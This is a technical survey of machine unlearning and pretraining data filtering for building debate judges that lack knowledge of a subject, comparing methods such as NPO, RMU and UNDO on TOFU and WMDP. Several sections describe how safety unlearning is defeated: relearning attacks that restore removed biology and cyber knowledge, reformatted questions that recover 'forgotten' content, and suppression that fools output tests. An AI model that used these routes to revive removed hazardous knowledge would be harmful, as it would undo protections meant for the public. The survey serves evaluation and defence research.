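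### What can be done without a reference

Most experimenters will have no reference model that was never taught the fact. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) built such references and then checked what they could have concluded without them. They trained nine small models from five families with five random seeds each, which gave 45 model-seed cells. In each cell, a model learned four made-up facts to forget and four to keep, while the reference went through the same training without the four facts to forget. They then produced 820 unlearned versions with various methods and settings.

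A common way to judge unlearning is to compare the model with the reference on the phrasings that appeared in training. The first result is that versions that did well on this comparison still retained much of the knowledge when the questions used new phrasings. Their loss (the negative log-probability of the right answer) was 2.82 nats lower than for facts a model had never learned, so the right answer was about 17 times as probable as it should have been.

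Yang and Yeung propose a screen based on answer probabilities that needs no reference. They measure how much the loss on each forgotten fact has changed since before the model learned it, and compare this with the change for made-up facts that no model has been trained on. If the change is lower for the forgotten facts as a group, the model still holds some knowledge of them. With four forgotten facts and four comparison facts, there are only 70 ways to divide the eight into two groups, so even the strongest possible result has a 1 in 70 chance of arising by luck. That chance is too high when screening 20 models at once. Using 16 comparison facts raises the number of ways to 4,845, and new made-up facts take almost no effort to produce.

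In the main check, the screen correctly rejected the model that still knew everything in all 45 cells, and accepted the never-taught reference in 44. It has three limits that matter for judges:

- Output suppression can defeat it. Yang and Yeung took a model with all its knowledge intact and subtracted a fixed penalty from the scores of the forgotten answers. This model passed the screen in 28 cells. In 12 it also passed every other output test, because the penalty happened to leave the answers about as improbable as they were for the reference.
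- It needs a copy of the model from before it learned the facts. Yang and Yeung had one because they added the facts themselves. A judge learned about vitamins during pretraining, and no earlier copy of it can read.
- It fails when a model can infer the facts. On *TOFU*, the reference had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, because their style gives much of them away. Newly invented questions had a loss of about 8. The screen therefore rejected every unlearned model, since none could look as ignorant as the made-up facts required.

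Inference is the hardest of these to overcome. Yang and Yeung prove, under some strong assumptions, that a method like theirs can succeed only if the available measurements show how well an ignorant model would do. For real subjects, the measurements often will not show this. For example, a model that never read about pellagra might still be able to work out the role of niacin, depending on what else it knows about maize, lime and vitamins. Asking questions about imaginary diseases cannot show whether it could.

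Fixed pass marks can't replace comparison with a reference model that was never taught the facts. Yang and Yeung tried some plausible pass marks, and the reference met all of them in only one of the 45 cells. When they retrained the reference, its loss on some facts shifted by about a nat, and by almost three nats in one family. One reference model is therefore a rough standard, and it is worth training several.

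Output tests can also miss a real deletion. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 classifiers with chosen examples left out, so they knew what each one lacked. A test based on the classifiers' predictions often missed the deletion. For 7.8% of the examples, the deletion became visible only when they examined a larger part of the hidden state. Classifiers are very different from debate judges, but finding no difference in the outputs is weak evidence either that a judge has a fact or that it lacks it.

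### When a judge leans against the truth

Kaleem's most consistent result was over-suppression, meaning that unlearned models gave the true answer less probability than a reference model that had never been taught it. On GPT-2, the reference gave the right city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats, or about 1 in 8,000, while the NPO models averaged −33 and −36. On Qwen3, the reference averaged −11.4 nats, the NPO models were 23 to 46 nats below the reference, and the RMU model was 8 below it. Every unlearned model, including those that passed the probes, had an AUROC against the reference of between 0.10 and 0.17.

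Part of the drop was general damage, since NPO also lowered the probability of the right city by 10 to 17 nats for the control people, whom no model had been trained on. For the forgotten people, it fell 7 to 44 nats further, depending on the model. The test takes little compute because it needs only output probabilities, but it also needs the reference.

Yang and Yeung's 2.82 nats is the opposite phenomenon, although Kaleem treats it as the same one. In their experiment a lower loss means a higher probability, so those models gave the forgotten facts too high a probability. A separate finding by Yang and Yeung does match, which is that NPO and gradient ascent (a simpler method that trains a model away from the forgotten text) tended to make the forgotten facts less probable than they were for the reference.

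Over-suppression could distort a verdict in a debate. Suppose that an ignorant judge gives niacin and thiamine equal probability, and that unlearning then lowers niacin by δ nats more than thiamine. The probability of the right verdict becomes

1/(1 + e^δ).

This is 27% with δ = 1 and 12% with δ = 2. Such a judge would score below chance before the debate, and the honest debater would have to overcome a prejudice that no ordinary layperson has. Debate would look worse than it is if the prejudice survived the arguments, and better than it is if the arguments removed it, because accuracy would then rise from an artificially low start.

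This is an inference from small models and one-token answers, and nobody has observed it in a debate judge. Kaleem's figures also give a reason to doubt it, because a judge's choice depends only on the difference between the two options, and unlearning may lower both. The models in that study still picked the right city out of 12 about 8% to 15% of the time, when guessing would give 8.3%. If unlearning had made only the true city less likely, they should almost never have picked it, so the wrong cities probably became less likely too. A judge may also answer with a letter, such as A or B, and it is unclear how far a penalty on the word "niacin" would carry over to the letter beside it. Still, it is easy to check for scores below chance, and an experimenter who looks only for scores above chance would miss the problem.

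### A checklist for the experimenter

1. Ask several hundred questions before any debate, in wordings that the unlearning data did not contain. Put each question twice, with the options in both orders, so that a preference for the first option does not pass for knowledge or ignorance.
2. Test naive accuracy against chance in both directions. With 400 independent two-choice questions, a score above about 55% suggests leftover knowledge, and one below about 45% suggests that the judge leans against the truth.
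3. Look at individual questions as well as the average, since the two faults can cancel out. If a judge is consistently right on some questions and consistently wrong on others, whatever the wording, it is probably not guessing.
4. Use a never-taught reference if there is any way to get one, preferably from several training runs, and compare the judge with that instead of with 50%. A never-taught model may score above chance because it can infer some answers, or below it because some wrong answers are more plausible than the truth. If a full-sized reference is out of reach, try the same unlearning recipe on a small model with invented facts.
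5. Compare the log-probabilities of both the right and the wrong options, each in more than one wording. A fall in the right answer alone is a warning sign, while a fall in both may be general damage.
6. Run at least one internal test and one relearning test, and give the relearning test a control that never learned the facts. If they disagree, report the judge as one that does not express the knowledge, and don't claim that it lacks it.

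## How much does unlearning remove?

The usual unlearning methods stop a model from giving answers that rely on the targeted facts, but when researchers retrain it on some of those facts, most of the others come back. Newer methods leave less of this knowledge in the model. Whether any of them could produce a usable judge depends first on whether the judge must forget particular documents or everything it knows about a subject.

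### Removing documents or removing a subject

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, point out that researchers use "unlearning" for two different tasks. They propose "untraining" for removing the influence of particular documents, as when someone asks a company to delete their data, and would keep "unlearning" for removing a whole subject, of which the forget set is only a sample.

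Untraining and removing a subject have different reference models, each trained without the data to be removed. Let D be all the training data, S the forget set and S_full every document in D about the subject. Untraining should produce a model like one trained on D without S, and removing the subject should produce one like a model trained on D without S_full.

The difference can be very large. Suppose that 10,000 pages of the training data blame pellagra on a lack of niacin, and the forget set contains one of them. The memorisation score measures how much the model's answer depends on that page:

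memorisation = P(right answer, trained on D) − P(right answer, trained on D without the page).

Here the score is close to zero because the other 9,999 pages contain the same fact. Perfect untraining would barely change the model, and it could still give the cause of pellagra.

A judge therefore needs the whole subject removed. Nobody can find all 10,000 pages, so the method has to generalise from a sample. Triantafillou and colleagues cite evidence that methods designed for untraining fail badly when the forget set contains only part of the unwanted data. They leave open how large the sample has to be.

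Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified set of documents. They class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression and RMU as obfuscation, because none of these methods guarantees that the resulting model will be like one retrained without the data.

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, reject the retrained model as a standard. They want guarantees about outputs, such as a limit on how often a model reveals private information. They would rather have a model that trained on someone's data and certifiably never reveals it than one that never saw the data but might reveal it anyway. That preference is reasonable for privacy but does not suit a judge. A judge has to be able to choose niacin once a debater has made the case for it, so a guarantee that it never names niacin would ruin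 the experiment. Alkhatib and colleagues are right, though, that two models with similar weights can behave very differently. An experimenter needs a judge that behaves like a model that was never taught the fact, both before and during the debate.

### What the methods do to a model

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on a text, which means raising the probability that the model gives to the words that come next. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set. Written as a quantity to minimise, its loss is

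L_GA = average over the forget set of log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the text y after the prompt x. The formula contains nothing about the retain set. It also has no floor, because a log-probability can keep falling forever. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model's general ability soon drops to zero and its answers turn to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. They blame the fact that the training doesn't ease off. In a simple classifier, each step still pushes with about the same force after the right answer's probability has fallen almost to zero.

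Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L_GD = −L_forget + α × L_retain,

where both terms on the right are ordinary losses and α sets how much the retained text counts. This protects the rest of the model to some extent, but the forget term still has no floor, and the right strength can be hard to find. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model that also knew addition and subtraction. It began with about 87% accuracy on both pairs of skills. With a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 7 millionths, it still got 83% of multiplications and divisions right. At 8 millionths, that fell to 1.5%, while addition and subtraction stood at 82%. At 20 millionths, addition and subtraction fell to 18%. At 30 millionths they were back at 80%, and some of the multiplication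 and division had returned too.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, makes the push fade as the fact becomes less probable. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and keeps only the rejected answer. Its loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β),

where r is the probability of the forgotten text divided by its probability before unlearning began, and β is a constant that the experimenter chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. Each step equals a gradient-ascent step multiplied by the weight

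w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start r is 1, so w is also 1. If β is 1, w falls to about 0.02 once the text is a hundredth as probable as before, and training on that text almost stops. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. NPO alone doesn't protect the retain set either, so researchers usually add the retain loss from gradient difference.

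*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes that NPO does not specify what the model should answer instead. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a finding that both gradient ascent and NPO may shift probability from the forgotten text to paraphrases of it. A judge trained this way might stop writing "niacin" but still pick "vitamin B3", which is the same substance.

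Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts on hidden states instead of answers. For text in the forget set, it pushes the hidden state h at a chosen layer towards a fixed random vector. For text in the retain set, it holds h close to its original value h₀:

L_RMU = average over the forget set of ‖h − c·u‖² + α × average over the retain set of ‖h − h₀‖².

Here u is the random direction, c sets how far along it the target lies, and the double bars denote the distance between two vectors. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a version in which the entries of u are random numbers between 0 and 1. After unlearning, the later layers receive much the same meaningless input whatever the forgotten text was about. This may also stop a judge from understanding a debate on the subject.

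None of these losses trains a model to behave like one that never learned the material, and neither do two simpler alternatives. Maximum-entropy unlearning trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on the text it is meant to forget. Training on random incorrect answers, which Deeb and Roger tried, teaches the model the wrong answers as if they were facts.

Unlearning can produce unnatural results, as it did when Lee and colleagues tried to remove Korean from a small bilingual model. Before unlearning, the model's loss on Korean text was 3.5 nats per token. Maximum-entropy unlearning raised it to 12.4, about what a blind guess among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give. Gradient difference raised it to 35, so the model gave the correct tokens far less probability than a blind guess would. Someone who has never learned Korean would have no reason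 to avoid the correct word. The gradient-difference result is an extreme case of the over-suppression that Kaleem measured.

### The early benchmarks

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. They estimated what the model would say if it had never trained on the books, then trained it to say that. This aim is close to what a judge needs, because the model was meant to answer as an ignorant model would, not just avoid the right answer. Deeb and Roger report that other researchers later recovered the information in several ways, including by simply changing the format of the questions.

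*TOFU* (2024) trains a model on biographies of 200 fictional authors, then tests methods for removing what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of them. The model learns the biographies in a short extra stage of training, so it takes little compute to repeat that stage without the chosen authors and produce a reference model that never learned about them. According to Zhang and colleagues, existing methods already struggled to forget 10% of the authors, while NPO with a retain loss gave the first reasonable results for 50% or more.

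Removing facts about invented authors is a poor test of whether unlearning can remove a subject that appears throughout a model's pretraining data. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provided a test on real science, with 4,157 four-option questions about knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer security. Experts wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. Li and colleagues also introduced the method now known as RMU. They report that it greatly lowered scores on their questions and mostly preserved scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and MT-Bench, which rates a model's conversation.

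Xiao, Xu and colleagues later applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), with worse results. The model's score fell from 57.6% to 28.7% on the computer-security questions and from 64.0% to 26.7% on the biology questions, where guessing would give 25%. But its MMLU score also fell, from 65.1% to 52.8% after the first removal and 45.5% after the second. By contrast, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as doing little harm to MMLU scores. The damage probably depends largely on the model, the retain set and how strongly the unlearning is applied, so a low score on the forgotten subject should always be reported with the same model's general score.

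### Retraining on some facts brings back others

An experimenter who looked only at a model's answers would be satisfied with a score near 25%. In their relearning test, Deeb and Roger retrained such models on some of the removed facts and scored them on the rest. Their main results concern facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining.

Deeb and Roger used the years of major twentieth-century events, because knowing the year of one seldom reveals the year of another. They also sorted the MMLU exam subjects into ten categories with little in common, using five for the test and five as the retain set. They built a third set from the WMDP questions, filtering out those that relied on the same information. They unlearned the facts as plain statements but tested them as multiple-choice questions, so that unlearning could not appear to succeed just because the model failed at one format.

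They tried gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answers, at strengths that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained material. The result is a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

It was at least 88% for every method on all three sets.

The recovery rate makes the methods look somewhat worse than they are, because it counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, a model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 53%, so roughly four fifths of the original model's advantage over guessing has still returned.

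The facts can survive even when unlearning is strong enough to ruin the rest of the model. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on the retained material had fallen to 25%, and accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after retraining.

The exception was a set of random birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a rate that low is not much better than guessing, so these two methods may have removed the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is therefore easy to reverse, though they tried only one such set.

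Testing an unlearning recipe on invented facts before applying it to a judge probably overstates how well it will work on vitamins, which the judge learned about in pretraining. The same caution applies to good results on *TOFU*.

### Making the facts harder to relearn

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for the quick return. The hidden states for different texts differ much more along some directions than along others. Xiao and colleagues ranked these directions in Llama-3.1-8B. Unlearning mostly changed the few directions with the largest differences, the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor components changed less, but what did change there was harder to undo. Their approximate formula for one direction is

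share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−k × σ² × T),

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and k is a constant. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, undoing the same share of the change takes a hundred times as many steps. The derivation treats the network as roughly linear near its current weights, so the numbers are only a guide.

Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss, which concentrates the changes where retraining has more trouble reaching them. They also combined it with an earlier technique, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which removes dominant components from each training update. They tried both approaches with RMU and with MLP breaking, which trains some parts of the network to produce outputs unrelated to their original ones. The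 table gives the results on the computer-security questions.

| Method | MMLU | Forgotten subject, after unlearning | Forgotten subject, after the relearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
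| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Retraining after ordinary RMU restored almost all the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove. With the combination in the last row, the model's accuracy after retraining stayed within about seven points of guessing, and the model lost almost none of its general knowledge. Adding only MCU to RMU made little difference, and most of the protection for the MMLU score came from CIR.

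The last row is the table's most promising result for a judge, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. A method can do well on a relearning test by making relearning difficult, without removing much knowledge. Deeb and Roger broke one such method, which adds noise to a model's representations to resist retraining, but only after an extensive search over training settings.

### Distilling what is left into another model

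Lee and colleagues took a different approach, first testing what a model's outputs reveal about its knowledge. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's output probabilities on both languages until the two gave nearly identical outputs. No unlearning method could have a better target, because the reference had never been taught Korean.

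Next, they retrained it on Korean, trying ten learning rates and using the result from whichever recovered the language fastest. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the reference learned it, although the two had behaved almost identically beforehand. A new model that started from random weights and was trained to copy the same reference learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. The same thing happened with multiplication and division. Imitating the reference had changed how the bilingual model responded to Korean text without removing its stored knowledge of the language.

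The new model had no Korean to hide, and it could learn only what was in the outputs it copied. This suggested a way to proceed without a never-taught reference:

1. Unlearn the material in the ordinary way. The resulting model is the teacher.
2. Take a new model with random weights, the student.
3. Train the student to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities on a large body of text. This is distillation, which developers already use to make smaller and cheaper models.

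Lee and colleagues did this with teachers made by gradient difference, maximum-entropy unlearning and RMU. In each case, the student was much slower to relearn than its teacher, and sometimes nearly as slow as a model never trained on the material. In the arithmetic experiment, which aimed to remove multiplication and division, the maximum-entropy teacher still got 1.3% of those problems right, along with 80% of additions and subtractions. The RMU teacher was worse on both counts, at 6.8% and 62%, and its student resisted relearning less well.

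Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher. They call this UNDO, for unlearn, noise, distil on outputs. The student's starting weights are

θ_student = (1 − α) × θ_teacher + α × β × N,

where N is a set of random weights. With α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and with α and β both equal to 1 it is a completely new model. The teacher then trains the student until it has regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material, or has been through the pretraining data once. A larger α makes the removed material harder to relearn and the repair longer.

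At its strongest, UNDO made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained without the material, using 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining took. It reduces labelling by more, since it needs labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. To build a judge that lacks nutrition science, developers might therefore need to label only a small sample of pages on the subject, rather than search the whole training set for all of them.

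These results come from models with 100 to 300 million weights. When Lee and colleagues tried UNDO on Gemma 2 2B and the WMDP questions, the model again relearned more slowly than after unlearning alone. However, it lost nearly 5 points on MMLU, and other methods balanced resistance to relearning against general performance about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect the distillation was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. They expect a developer with more compute and the original data to do better, which is plausible but untested.

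A judge made this way copies its teacher's faults along with its skills. If unlearning has left the teacher biased against the true answer, distillation will probably pass the bias on. The bias will also be harder to notice, because the judge will do well on a relearning test.

The other concern is that facts about nutrition appear in text on many subjects, so they are less clearly bounded than a language or an arithmetic operation. A teacher that no longer links niacin to pellagra might still reveal the link when it predicts a passage on why millers add niacin to flour, and the student would then learn it again. Nobody seems to have tested how much a student learns this way about a subject as scattered as nutrition.

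### Damage to the rest of the judge

A judge must still be able to follow an argument about the subject it has unlearned, but unlearning can weaken related skills. In the arithmetic experiment, removing multiplication and division cut accuracy on addition and subtraction from about 87% to 80% with the maximum-entropy method and to 62% with RMU, even though both were in the retain set. Unlearning can also reduce fluency. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, RMU raised the model's loss on Wikipedia text by 21% when it removed computer security and by 30% when it removed biology. The combination in the last row of the table raised it by only 0.1%.

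*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes part of the problem to RMU disturbing hidden states indiscriminately, when forgotten and retained knowledge overlap in them. Nutrition and cooking probably overlap a good deal, as do medical and legal arguments about causes.

The usual general tests can miss some of this damage. MMLU mostly measures knowledge, and the loss on Wikipedia text measures how well a model predicts ordinary prose. A judge might do well on both and still fail to follow a four-step argument. To check, an experimenter could give the unlearned judge and the original model the same debates about a story that neither has read. These debates don't involve the forgotten subject, so if the unlearned judge does worse, the likely cause is general damage.

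Unlearning may also change how readily a judge believes claims. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one associated with truthfulness in two models of about 7 billion weights. Both still unlearned the target subject, but they also scored higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The choice of vector can therefore alter how a model treats claims on other subjects. If a random vector happened to make a judge more credulous or more suspicious, the experimenter might attribute the change to ignorance. Repeating the unlearning with several random vectors would give some idea of the size of this effect.

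### Where the subject ends

Whoever removes a subject from a model also has to decide which facts belong to it. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. They also ask whether forgetting Stephen King covers only his life, or also his novels and the films based on them.

Li and colleagues chose what to remove based on danger, so they wanted to remove specialist knowledge close to a hazardous use and keep general biology and general computer security. For a judge, the choice should depend on what laypeople know. In the pellagra debate, that means removing knowledge of how lime affects the two vitamins, as well as knowledge of what causes the disease.

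The methods differ in how far their effects spread beyond the forget set. Deeb and Roger found that RMU worked better than gradient difference when the forget set covered the right subject but not necessarily the tested facts. Gradient difference worked best when the forget set had the same multiple-choice format as the test and the training affected only the answers. For a short list of facts, then, gradient difference may be precise enough, though it risks leaving the model able to recall the same facts when they are worded differently. RMU is a more natural choice for a whole subject, but it is more likely to also remove some common knowledge.

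An experimenter can reduce that risk by filling the retain set with text on closely related topics, such as recipes, farming manuals, food labels and school chemistry. A retain set of ordinary web text does little to protect knowledge of these topics. To check what was removed, the experimenter could put several hundred questions to a group of laypeople and then to the judge, covering both the knowledge meant to be removed and the knowledge meant to be kept. If most of the laypeople can answer that oranges contain vitamin C and the judge no longer can, the unlearning has removed too much.

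Even a perfect boundary would not separate everything. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to subjects that correspond to an identifiable set of training documents, because a general ability may come from many kinds of text. For example, a model may have learned to tell a cause from a coincidence partly from medical writing, and a judge needs that ability to see why the healthy villagers count against thiamine.

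## What does leaving the subject out of pretraining achieve?

Data exclusion keeps a model from acquiring knowledge of the subject, so nobody has to remove it later. If the exclusion is complete, the judge is itself a never-taught model. It has no suppressed knowledge that retraining could revive, and no earlier training has pushed it away from the true answer. The hard part is finding the text to leave out, since a pretraining set can contain hundreds of millions of documents.

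### How a filter decides what to remove

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe one such filter in detail. They wanted to keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a biological weapon, and they used the biology questions from WMDP to measure what it had learned. Their filter takes five steps:

1. Collect examples. They began with 24,453 scientific papers on the unwanted biology and 66,360 on general biology. The same knowledge also appears outside papers, so they had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles.
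2. Build a word list. A larger language model picked out technical terms from 15,231 of the unwanted papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, and the unwanted papers account for at least 40% of each term's occurrences in the labelled papers.
3. Flag documents. The filter flags any document that contains two or more of the terms. This is only a text search, so it costs almost nothing.
4. Score the flagged documents. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads each flagged document in pieces and estimates the probability that a piece contains the unwanted knowledge.
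5. Apply a threshold. The filter removes a document if any piece scores above a number that the experimenter has chosen.

An experimenter who wants a stricter filter can stop after step 3 and remove everything flagged.

A filter's recall is the share of relevant documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of caught documents that are relevant. On a labelled test set of papers and web pages, the word list had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%. Its precision was probably much lower on ordinary web text. It flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining set, but the classifier rated only 0.94% of the set as more likely than not to be relevant. If the classifier was right, about eight in nine flagged documents were irrelevant.

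The threshold sets the balance between the two errors. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02% of documents from the text for the last stage of training, and a threshold of 0.0105 removed 4.96%. The word list alone removed 9.36%.

Needless removals matter more when filtering for a judge than when filtering for safety, because they can take away things that laypeople know. Suppose a nutrition filter has "niacin" and "thiamine" on its list. It would flag a page explaining the label on a cereal packet, but miss a page explaining that a lack of vitamin B3 causes a skin disease if the page used no listed term. Even with 98% recall, a filter would leave the model 200 of every 10,000 pages that give the cause of pellagra.

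### What the filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture with more science and more examples of following instructions. The strong filter used the word list alone in both stages. The weak filter used the word list alone for the web text and added the classifier, at the 0.0105 threshold, for the richer mixture. To keep the amount of training equal, they trained the filtered models on slightly more than one pass through the remaining text. Building and running even the most computationally demanding version of the filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

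| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 questions open to shortcuts | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Biology answers scored one at a time | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general exam questions) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

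Guessing would give 25% in the first five rows. Filtering did little or no harm to general ability. The weak filter's higher average is probably noise, because it comes mostly from one reading test on which the unfiltered model's scores differ by almost five points between two of the paper's tables.

How much biology the strongly filtered model knew depends on which row one reads. With four options, the earlier formula for the share of known answers becomes

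*k* = (4*a* − 1)/3,

where *a* is accuracy. It gives 20% for the full set of questions, 13% once the shortcut questions are gone, and roughly zero when the model scores each answer separately. An experimenter who used only the first figure would think the filter had failed on a fifth of the questions.

### Questions that give away their answers

Much of the difference comes from how people write multiple-choice questions. On the biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the four options without the question, and the models picked the right one 50% to 55% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest. Its stated training cutoff is three months before the questions became public, so it had probably not memorised them.

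They then set aside the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly. The remaining 868 still include questions that one or two of the models guessed correctly. Subtracting the 405 from each model's total gives scores of 27% to 34% on these 868 questions from the options alone. The filtered models scored 34% to 35% when they also saw the questions, so the wording of the options could account for a good part of what looks like leftover knowledge.

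Scoring the answers one at a time removes most of these clues. The experimenter shows the model the question with each answer separately, then compares the length-adjusted probabilities it gives the four answers. Both filtered models scored close to chance on this test. The format is also harder, and even the unfiltered model scored only 36%, so the test may miss some knowledge that a judge could use when it sees the options side by side.

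A debate judge sees the answers side by side, so clues in how they are written would raise its naive accuracy. If the correct answer is usually longer and more carefully qualified, a judge that knows no biology will start well above 50% and have less to gain from the debate. Human test-takers can use the same clues, but here they will lead the experimenter to overestimate what the judge knows. Experimenters can check for this by showing the judge both answers without the question, then rewriting or dropping the pairs if it picks the right one much more than half the time.

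Filtered models might also do badly because the filter removed so many exam-style documents that they never learned how to take a test. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and a filtered one extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, screened with the word list. Each model gained about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

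### Teaching the subject back

The same researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the unwanted papers, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models remained resistant throughout, and by the paper's estimate their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models protected by methods applied after pretraining.

Deeb and Roger's test retrains a model on some facts and checks whether others return. Here, by contrast, the fine-tuning text included papers used to write the test questions, so a model that improves may be learning the tested facts for the first time. The result therefore mostly measures how long it takes to teach the subject. Still, these models did not recover quickly, as they should have if they had much of that biology still stored.

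For a judge, a milder version of the test may be more informative, because an experimenter may well want to fine-tune the judge to follow instructions or give its verdict in a fixed form. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text that had no particular connection with the removed biology, and the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. They also tested circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts a finished model's hidden states on an unwanted subject, and its effect quickly wore off. A filtered judge should therefore stay ignorant through ordinary fine-tuning, while a judge made by circuit breaking might regain its knowledge before the first debate.

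### A filter that did less

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a much weaker effect from a similar experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They wanted to exclude knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a set of dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of science, mathematics, code or prose. They describe this as a 33% reduction in accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. By the formula above, the share of known answers fell from about 12% to 8%. The effect was small partly because the model, whose size they give only as "medium", had little of this knowledge to remove.

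The team had no labelled documents for choosing a classifier, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some by answering harmless science questions, and used a version without the usual refusals to answer dangerous ones. Sonnet, working from a written definition of harmful content, was also the best classifier of these documents, with an F1 score of 0.96 against 0.94 for a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining set, so the team scanned it with the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. Models pretrained on the resulting text scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than models pretrained without a filter.

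Chen and colleagues suspect that the documents written for the test were unlike real pretraining text. Whatever the cause, a classifier's score on a test set poorly predicts what a model will learn from the text that gets through. Someone building a judge would do better to pretrain small models on the filtered text and test them on the subject.

### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole document, even if only two sentences of it are about medicine. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, which is close to what a judge for medical debates would need.

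They first had to label tokens, and there were too many to label by hand. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's hidden states down into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They found 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, and the label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They used these labels to train a small classifier that needed little compute, which then labelled the whole pretraining set.

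The filter can treat a medical token in two ways:

- Loss masking leaves the token in the text but does not train the model to predict it. The model can still read it when predicting what follows.
- Token removal also replaces the token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They express the effect of filtering as a slowdown, which is how many times more computation a filtered model used than an unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

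The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering made them slightly worse at biology but not noticeably worse at other sciences or the humanities. Undoing token removal also took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing RMU.

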